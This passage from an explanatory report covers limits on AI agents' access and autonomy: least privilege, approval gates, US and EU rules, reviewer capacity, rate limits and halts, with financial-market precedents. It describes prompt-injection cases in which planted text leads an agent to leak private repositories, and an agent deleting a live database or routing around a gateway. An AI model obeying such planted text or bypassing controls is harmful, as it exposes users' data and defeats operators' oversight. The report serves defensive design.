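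Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would let agents hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In critical infrastructure, they would limit access to the length of one task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They treat expiring access as a way to make high-stakes roles acceptable, whereas the agencies would rather keep agents out of such roles for now. Neither group tested its position. Expiry protects much better against theft than against an agent's own errors, so the agencies have the stronger case wherever one error could do irreversible damage.

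Bengio and colleagues found that official bodies in the United States, China and Singapore all recommend some form of least privilege for agents, and China's industry ministry advises against letting agents use administrator privileges at all. They also note that this guidance is not yet enforceable regulation.

### Letting software choose the permissions

Somebody has to decide which permissions each task needs. An engineer could list them by hand for an agent that does ten kinds of job, but not for one that takes any request staff type. Noyan tested whether software could choose the permissions, using 600 written office tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. The riskiest permissions counted for three points, the middle group for two and the safest for one, so an agent that held all 15 had an exposure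 of 31 points.

The system combined three limits. A fixed ceiling removed permissions that a department never uses. A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, predicted from each task's description which permissions it needed. Rules banned certain pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allowed that department to combine them. The table gives the results for the 100 tasks not used in training.

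| What limited the permissions | Exposure removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all 15 for every task) | 0% | 0% |
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Model's reading of the task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and model | 84.4% | 23% |
| Ceiling, model and banned pairs | 84.4% | 23% |

The two columns should be read together because the exposure measure counts every permission removed as an improvement, even one the task needed. A system that refused everything would score 100%. The starting point also makes the reduction look larger, since few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions. Compared with the department ceiling, which is closer to normal practice, adding the model removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure, which is still a large reduction.

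No version met both of the standards for real use that Noyan had set before the tests. A system had to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and score at least 0.90 for precision, a measure of how many of the permissions it grants are necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, came closer on denials, at 11%, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, against 23% for the small model. At a 23% denial rate, the power-plant agent would be stopped in about nine of its 40 monthly tasks. Those stops would be a nuisance in routine maintenance, but in network defence they could delay action.

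Another weakness of the model is that an attacker who can alter the task description can get it to grant whatever the altered version seems to need. The banned pairs are meant as a backstop for that case, but they proved crude. When the model was bypassed, they cut the exposure of three departments by between 11.5% and 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They changed nothing in the other three departments.

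Noyan traces much of the remaining error to permissions that are too coarse. The permission "read the database" covers both harmless lookups and searches through confidential records, and it accounted for 34% of the unnecessary exposure that the model left. Splitting it would probably help more than using a better model. However, no agent carried out any of the tasks in the test, and findings about permissions for email and documents may be of little use for valves and breakers.

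### Charging an agent for the access it holds

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which avoids having to predict every permission in advance. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission has an expiry time and a per-minute price. The agent pays from a budget that refills slowly, and if the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline. The agent can see the prices when it plans its work, so it has a reason to choose the less powerful tool and to return access early.

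In one example, the system charges 1 unit a minute for permission to read, 3 for permission to write and 9 for administrator rights. A multiplier raises the charge as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, in this case untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present in the session. It is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third. An element still counts after the agent gives up the access that brought it in, because the agent may retain what it read.

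Suppose the agent has to repair public software and has already read public comments, which count as untrusted text. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute, while reading and writing together use 12, since (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. An agent that reads for six minutes and then adds write access for another six uses 93 units, including extra units for repeated requests. An agent that requests both at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240.

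The same example includes an attack in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The budget limits how much the agent can read, but only the ban on the full combination prevents publication. Parkinson and colleagues chose all the numbers to make the mechanism visible, and they present the example as an illustration, not a test. Nobody yet knows whether the prices would affect a language model's behavior.

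They also concede that an attacker could deliberately drain the budget and block legitimate work, but they class this as a loss of availability rather than a safety failure. That distinction makes sense for a coding assistant but not for an agent that defends a network, because an intruder could provoke the agent into making so many requests that it had no access left when the real attack began.

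### Safe permissions that combine into dangerous ones

Least privilege limits the permissions of one user or program at a time. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this is not enough for agents, because permissions that look harmless separately can become dangerous when agents work together. In one of his invented examples, an agent writes a market-risk report and adds evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something the first agent wants. The first agent therefore controls the evidence for that decision, even though it has no power to approve anything.

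Parisel's method looks for such arrangements before anything goes wrong. It links one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only the links that span distant parts of the organisation. The distance between two resources is d = F × 2^−(2D + 1), where D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. In his example, two sensitive resources within the same finance team are 0.014 apart, while one in finance and one in engineering are 0.219 apart. With a threshold of 0.219, the method keeps only the second link. It then treats each agent as able to do whatever the agents it influences can do, and checks whether any agent could sway its own approver or join two areas that policy keeps separate.

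That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since influencing an agent is not the same as commanding it. In an organisation where many agents exchange messages, the method might flag much of their useful cooperation. Parisel gives no measurements from a real organisation, so the number of false warnings is unknown, and the threshold is a policy choice. The underlying problem is real, however. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which text planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The user might reasonably have given the agent permission to read public text, to read private code and to publish.

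The argument also casts doubt on official advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners, who suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and that a person be added only when the stakes are high. If the agents all read the same tampered evidence, their approvals are not independent checks. An operator that relies on agents to approve one another should at least give them separate sources of information. The agencies' other recommendations are sounder. They would divide reading information and taking action between different agents, and bar every agent from changing its own privileges.

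### Emergency overrides and old equipment

Just-in-time access creates a new point of failure, because nobody can get in if the service that issues credentials breaks down during an emergency. Operators therefore often keep an override, known as break-glass access, that lets a person skip the usual request. Feaver's paradox of control suggests that staff may start to use the override for ordinary work if the normal route is slow. If the power plant used its override just once a month and left it open for a day each time, that would add 288 live hours a year, more than the 240 hours of all the agent's planned tasks.

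An override should therefore expire like any other permission and cover only the systems involved in the emergency. Only people should be able to invoke it. Frequent use is a sign that the normal rules are too tight. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme in which the owner reviews any permission that an agent borrows repeatedly. They stress that regular use shows that the agent needs the access, not that permanent access would be safe. If engineers override the rules every week to adjust the same valve, the plant should write a narrow rule for that valve.

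Old equipment is harder to secure. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that many plants rely on older machines with limited computing power, which makes it harder to connect AI to them securely. Some industrial controllers use one shared password, or none, and do not support credentials that expire. The usual solution is to put a gateway in front of them. The gateway keeps the permanent password, gives the agent a session for one task and passes on only the commands allowed for that task.

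This moves the standing access from the agent to the gateway. That is an improvement, because the plant can guard and monitor one modern computer more easily than dozens of old controllers, but anyone who takes over the gateway gains access to everything behind it. The arrangement also works only if there is no other way to reach the controllers. Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding assumption in their design, and it is especially hard to satisfy in a plant that contractors have been extending for 30 years. A forgotten maintenance modem would let an intruder, or an agent that searched for another route, bypass the gateway.

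## Which actions wait for a person

An agent with a half-hour credential can still make a mistake before the credential expires. Where one mistake could be serious, an operator can add an approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves it. Gates take up people's time and delay useful work, so the operator has to decide which actions need one.

### Four grades of autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, published a ten-level scale of machine autonomy. Four levels are enough for most AI agents. The table shows how they apply to the power-plant agent when it is set to change a turbine setting.

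| Grade | What the agent does | If no engineer responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends a setting, which an engineer enters by hand | Nothing changes |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the change and makes it once an engineer agrees | Nothing changes |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the change and makes it ten minutes later unless an engineer objects | The setting changes |
| Acts and reports | Makes the change and records it | The setting has already changed |

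The biggest step is from requiring an engineer's approval to giving the engineer a veto, because the system then acts unless someone stops it. If the engineer is distracted, an action that needs approval is only delayed, but a mistaken action subject to a veto goes ahead, so a veto protects the plant only while somebody is watching.

The first two grades need different access. An agent that only advises never needs permission to write to the controls, while one that acts after approval needs it at some point. The plant should therefore issue that credential only once the engineer has agreed. Otherwise, only an instruction stops the agent from acting before approval, and an instruction failed to protect Jason Lemkin's database.

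### Sorting actions among the grades

The grades apply to actions rather than to whole agents. An agent may be free to read sensor logs but need approval to operate a valve. The designer can sort its actions by how easily people could reverse them, how much they affect at once and how much harm they could do.

If staff can quickly undo a mistake, it is usually safe for them to hear about it afterwards. An action should count as reversible only if somebody could undo it before it did harm. An operator can close a circuit breaker again within seconds, but that doesn't undo the damage if a factory's furnace has already cooled. Some irreversible actions hardly matter. Nobody can unsend an email, but most misdirected emails are harmless.

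The rule for when an agent needs a person's approval should count the agent's total actions, because small ones add up. Isolating one infected laptop is minor and reversible, but isolating 5,000 could stop an army headquarters from working, and an agent could do that one harmless-looking step at a time. The rule might let the agent isolate five machines an hour and require a person's approval for the sixth.

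Waiting for a person also has risks. An agent that finds an intruder on a laptop should probably isolate the laptop at once and report, because the intruder may spread in the meantime and an analyst can easily reconnect it. If the intruder is on the server that carries a command post's communications, isolating the server could do more damage than the intruder would. A person should make that decision, even though waiting gives the intruder more time.

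Some US agencies already require human review or oversight for certain uses of AI. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight where an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on areas such as safety or critical infrastructure. It also lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

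The designer has to do this sorting in advance, because an agent that misjudges an action will probably misjudge its importance too. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form too early because it expected another confirmation page. If it had been deciding which clicks needed approval, it would presumably have made that one without asking. An attacker who can plant text in front of an agent can also cause it to treat a dangerous step as routine. And an agent trained to finish tasks may have learned to treat requests for approval as obstacles. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said at a conference in October, "You can't expect the model to protect itself," and he wanted the controls outside both the agent and the model (MeriTalk, 2026).

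No designer can list every action in advance, and a command that is usually safe can be dangerous while a backup pump is out for repair. Two rules help. Any action that isn't on the list waits for a person. The agent may also ask for approval when the list doesn't require it, but it may never skip approval when the list does.

### What US rules require for weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department last updated it in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Under the directive's central rule, designers must ensure that commanders and operators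 can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. American diplomats explained at a United Nations meeting in 2018 that human judgment can cover broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander might exercise it by choosing an area, a period and a type of target, then letting the weapon find targets within those limits. If the weapon can't finish within the commander's intended limits, it must stop or request further input. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined. The directive therefore leaves room for all four grades of autonomy.

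The strictest safeguard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a review by senior leaders, before development of a weapon begins and again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in an urgent case. Congress has since required the department to report waivers of the directive to the defence committees, with the reasons for each and its expected duration (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*).

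The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't govern an Army agent that finds and acts against an intruder on a network. The senior review also doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, because a person still selects them. Maven helped speed up thousands of strikes against Iran without falling under the strictest part of the policy, although other Pentagon rules on AI apply to it. The House version of the defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says this would be a "big change". *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes that the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, count as a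 weapon system.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

The memorandum requires systems that people can monitor and correct, and it holds commanders accountable for lawful use. But it also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without specifying whether a senior review or an approval gate counts as one. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons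 or by systems that recommend targets.

In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition, and international pledges on the subject are not US law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang points out that this bill wouldn't stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the committee's bill, a president could therefore make the final decision alone, but from options that software had drawn up.

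The same Senate bill would put much of the directive into law and add detail. Military AI systems the bill covers would need human supervision, a way for people to intervene or terminate an action, a fail-safe that returns control to people, and records of why the system selected a target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which might eventually show how often people catch errors. But the bill would not require a person to approve every strike, because a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it could meet the requirement for a way to intervene.

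Neither bill is law. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed that month. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the next Congress would have to start again.

### European duties for infrastructure

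The European Union's AI Act covers civilian infrastructure but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (undue trust in a machine's output), disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

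These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, these articles do not require a utility to give its overseers a way to stop an AI system, although other safety laws may.

The duties will also cover less than "critical infrastructure" suggests. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components as systems that protect equipment or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that repels intruders from a power company's network would probably fall outside the category, as would one that only schedules maintenance crews. The Act requires that people be able to intervene, which a veto can provide. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching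 faces in a crowd.

### Limits written into a supplier's contract

In early 2026 AI companies and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier may decide that some actions must wait for a person. On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that AP describes as protecting against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

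Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

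The court had to decide only whether the Pentagon's fear of acting too late was reasonable, not whether that danger is greater than the mistaken action Anthropic feared. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges noted Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training Claude to refuse, and that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. This points to a real weakness in trained refusals, which is that a commander can't see where they begin and may discover one in the middle of an operation. With an approval gate in the surrounding software, everyone knows in advance which action will stop and who can approve it.

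OpenAI has kept its Pentagon work while announcing similar limits. Principles it published in July rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes automated decisions or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract wording OpenAI released in February was narrower, barring its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If that wording still applies, the limit depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon is rewriting and which doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The department could then loosen OpenAI's limit by changing the directive, without amending the contract.

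The June memorandum makes such limits harder to enforce. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. Any military has good reason to worry about depending on one supplier. But if suppliers can't enforce limits and Congress hasn't set any, the Pentagon alone decides which of its actions need a person's approval, and it can change that decision without a public vote.

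### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

All these rules assume that a person who can stop a bad action will recognise it as bad. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested part of that assumption in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

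Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice, while those who knew a little were prone to automation bias. The effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for soldiers and plant engineers, a one-day introductory course might make them worse reviewers than no course. However, the participants were members of the public, with no lives at stake and none of the habits that come from using one system for years. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training matters than of how often a professional would defer to the AI.

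Reviewers also need to know the conditions and tasks for which a system has been tested. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, point out that a model trained on aerial images of Houston won't necessarily work on images of Russia or Germany, and that its users can't always tell when its performance has dropped. They are especially wary of chat-style assistants meant for everything from identifying enemy units to sending commands to vehicles. When it's unclear which tasks have been tested, people are likely to use such an assistant for untested ones.

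The Patriot air-defence system shows how supervision can fail even with trained crews. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the battery's electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

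Ten days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders had responded to the first accident by keeping launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The battery was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired. The standby setting was the only thing preventing a launch, and the officer removed it without meaning to order a shot. Such a safeguard only works if the person controlling it knows that removing it lets the system fire.

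The Patriot's software followed fixed rules, and people could have died if its crews had hesitated over a real missile. Reviewers of an office agent have neither problem, but nearly all the requests they see are harmless, and published figures suggest that they approve most of them with little scrutiny. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published a month earlier, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

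A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that share were sensible. To judge the reviewers, we would need to know how many of the bad requests they approved, which Anthropic's figures don't include. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may suit a programmer who can restore an earlier version of the code, but it is a poor model for a turbine, where a mistake can cause damage that can't be undone.

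### What two reviewers can check in a day

Suppose a military network's agents propose 600 actions a day, and two reviewers work eight hours each. If the reviewers take no breaks and do nothing else, each action gets 96 seconds of one reviewer's time. That is enough to check one firewall rule, but not to find out whether somebody's operation is running on a server that an agent proposes to shut down.

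Even 96 seconds is optimistic, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose both reviewers work the same shift, all the requests arrive at random during it, and review times vary widely. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts as s × ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the reviewers are busy. If reviews average 90 seconds, the reviewers are busy 94% of the time and the average wait is about 11 minutes. If they cut the average review to 60 seconds, the wait falls below 40 seconds. They can therefore eliminate almost the whole queue by reading a little less carefully, and anyone waiting for the network to be fixed will want them to.

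Military targeting can leave far less time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that with less time, supervision becomes rubber-stamping. One officer reviewing all of Maven's reported 1,000 recommendations an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. In practice, many people share the work and not every recommendation leads to a strike, but the calculation shows how quickly software can fill the time people have for review.

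Critics of requiring human approval for every action say that it costs too much and soon becomes a formality. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, doubted at the October conference that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would give the tools narrow privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back. An official from Customs and Border Protection replied that a human always has to be in the loop, which conflicts with Rojas's position only if being in the loop means approving every action.

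An operator can instead require approval for a few actions and let the rest proceed. Anthropic estimated in its February study that 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, about five of the 600 daily actions would need approval, and the reviewers could spend more than three hours on each. A network or a power plant probably has a higher share of dangerous actions than the coding work that dominates Anthropic's data, and the company used Claude to classify the actions. But even if the share were six times as high, reviewers would have 32 minutes for each action that needed approval.

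People may also pay more attention to each approval request if there are fewer of them. In an experiment with simulated baggage images, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who sees 600 requests, almost all of them fine, is like the volunteers who rarely saw a target. Removing the trivial requests raises the share that deserve refusal. The volunteers were looking for objects in pictures rather than judging an agent's plan, so the size of the effect may differ.

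The drawback is that nobody checks the other 570 or so actions before they happen. Some will be wrong, and the designer may have put a few in the wrong grade. Software can screen some of these actions. Anthropic built a second model to block Claude Code's riskier actions without asking the user, and reported that it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. A screen like that is useful for actions that staff can undo, but a plant shouldn't rely on it for irreversible ones.

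Approval is sometimes impossible because the link between a weapon and its operator has failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the strongest military case for autonomy, but also notes that without the link nobody can recall a weapon that has made a mistake. The approval then has to come earlier, when a commander sends the weapon out with limits on where, for how long and against what it may act. The commander still has time to think at that point, but has to approve a range of possible actions without knowing which one the weapon will take.

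An operator should test whether each of its gates works. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons to test whether the staff notice them. A utility could likewise add a few requests that ought to be refused to the queue each month and count how many its reviewers approve, after making sure that the agent can't carry them out. If the reviewers approve most of them, the gate adds delay and very little protection. The reviewers may need better evidence than the agent's own summary, more time for each request, or fewer requests.

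## Delays, rate limits and automatic halts

Approval gates delay only the actions that someone judged serious enough to need approval. An agent takes its other actions without waiting, and if it starts making mistakes, the number it makes before someone stops it depends on how fast it works. An operator can limit that speed without changing the agent's access or autonomy.

### Counting what happens before the stop

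Suppose the power-plant agent may adjust turbine settings without approval, and a fault makes it change them twice a second. An engineer needs 60 seconds to notice the problem, 120 seconds to decide that the agent is to blame and 20 seconds to cut it off. The number of changes the agent completes in the meantime is

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is the number of actions per second and the three times are for noticing, deciding and stopping. In this case N = 2 × (60 + 120 + 20) = 400. If the plant's software lets through only one change a minute, the agent completes three changes before the same engineer stops it.

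Better alarms also help, but not as much. If the engineer noticed the fault in 10 seconds instead of 60, the agent would still complete 300 changes. The cap of one change a minute prevents more than 99% of the 400, and it works even if the engineer is slow.

The formula counts actions rather than harm, and a single action can do serious harm, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database. It also treats the time people take to notice a fault as fixed, although they may take longer if the fault unfolds slowly. If nobody notices for three months, as with Claude's break-ins, an agent limited to one change a minute could still make almost 130,000 changes.

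### Four kinds of limit

An operator can slow an agent down or stop it automatically in several ways, and each fails under different conditions.

| Limit | What it does | Example at the plant | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed delay | Holds each action for a set time before it takes effect | Every change waits five minutes | Nobody checks the waiting changes |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions in a given time | One change a minute | One action does the damage, or the fault lasts for weeks |
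| Cap on total effect | Caps what all the actions add up to | Output may move by 5% a day at most | The harm is of a kind the cap doesn't count |
| Automatic halt | Stops the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold | The agent loses write access if the turbine vibrates too much | The threshold is wrong, or the sensor is |

A five-minute delay is longer than the 200 seconds the engineer needs, so in principle the engineer could cancel every faulty change before it took effect. This works only if the mistake is visible in the request. If the first sign of trouble is a vibrating turbine, the delay only postpones the trouble by five minutes. A delay also doesn't reduce the number of changes. The faulty agent would have 600 waiting after five minutes, and they would then take effect at two a second.

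With an automatic halt, software detects the fault and cuts the agent off instead of the engineer. If this takes one second, the agent completes two changes in that time. But the software can react only to what it measures, so a halt triggered by vibration won't catch an agent that is slowly overheating a bearing.

These limits should apply to the equipment rather than to each agent. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had been limited to one action a minute, together they could still have taken about 700 a minute. The plant could avoid this by enforcing its cap at the gateway in front of the turbine controls, which every agent's commands must pass through.

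### The flash crash of 2010

The best-measured precedent comes from finance, because exchanges record the time of every trade and trading software has long been faster than the people who supervise it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The timeline in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total.

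The program limited its selling speed by aiming for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. But heavy trading doesn't mean there are many willing buyers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that trading volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program tied to a share of volume would then try to sell about eight times as fast. The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. An operator would repeat this mistake by letting an agent act faster when its network is busier, since faults and attacks also make a network busy.

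High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, made the fall worse, though Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that they didn't cause it. They bought some of the contracts at first, then sold aggressively as buyers became scarce. Each firm's program worked as designed, so a check on any one program might have found nothing wrong.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. In the next three minutes the contract rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4%, according to Senate testimony by the exchange's chairman, Duffy (2010). Five seconds is too short for people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped by interrupting the rush to sell and giving buyers' orders time to arrive. Nobody can test what would have happened without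 it, but Kirilenko and colleagues regard short pauses followed by an orderly reopening as an effective safeguard. They prefer such pauses to taxes or limits on fast traders, because they expect those traders to pass the costs on to slower investors.

The pause applied to only one contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some of those prices came from stub quotes, placeholder offers at prices such as a penny or $100,000 that nobody expected to trade at. According to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for securities firms, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned stub quotes that November, and new price bands block trades in a share outside a set price range. A plant's controllers could likewise reject any turbine setting outside a safe range, whoever sends it.

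A financial exchange can halt trading for everyone on it. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes similar halts for military AI but concedes that nobody has that kind of central control on a battlefield.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders, and orders beyond preset financial limits, before they reached the market. Most of the rule took effect the following July. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, concluded that its controls complied.

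On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran the software. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function. When new orders reactivated it that morning, it kept trading after the orders were complete.

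Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it owed others another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before trading began, because from about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails that named the disabled function. Knight hadn't designed those messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up soon after the market opened at 9:30, so most of the 45 minutes was spent deciding what to do and stopping the system. The technology team searched for the cause while the system kept trading, and Knight had no procedure that told them when to disconnect it. One attempted repair removed the new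 code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and they began to malfunction in the same way.

Staff could have prevented much of the loss if they had been under orders to disconnect the system before looking for the cause. Such orders would also have interrupted legitimate business whenever an alarm was false, but a firm that can lose $10 million a minute should accept many false alarms.

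The Knight account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit could have stopped the trading within seconds. Staff had to remember the limits because the monitoring screen didn't show them, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, since it already used them for some of one trading group's strategies.

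The firm also had controls on orders before they reached the faulty software, but too few on the orders the software sent out. For an AI agent, this suggests putting the cap as close as possible to the equipment the agent controls. A cap on the instructions people give the agent would miss the same kind of fault, where one reasonable request turns into thousands of commands.

WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The firm's original review had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It hadn't considered what would happen if the order software failed. Ten months before the collapse, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used leftover test data for live prices, and it had responded with fixes for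 that problem.

### Do halts calm a market or hurry it?

Market-wide halts have a more mixed record. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that these halts appeared to calm the market and did no harm. However, the working group consisted of exchanges and their industry advisers, who were judging the exchanges' own rules. Much of its evidence was that price swings subsided after trading resumed, which might have happened without a halt.

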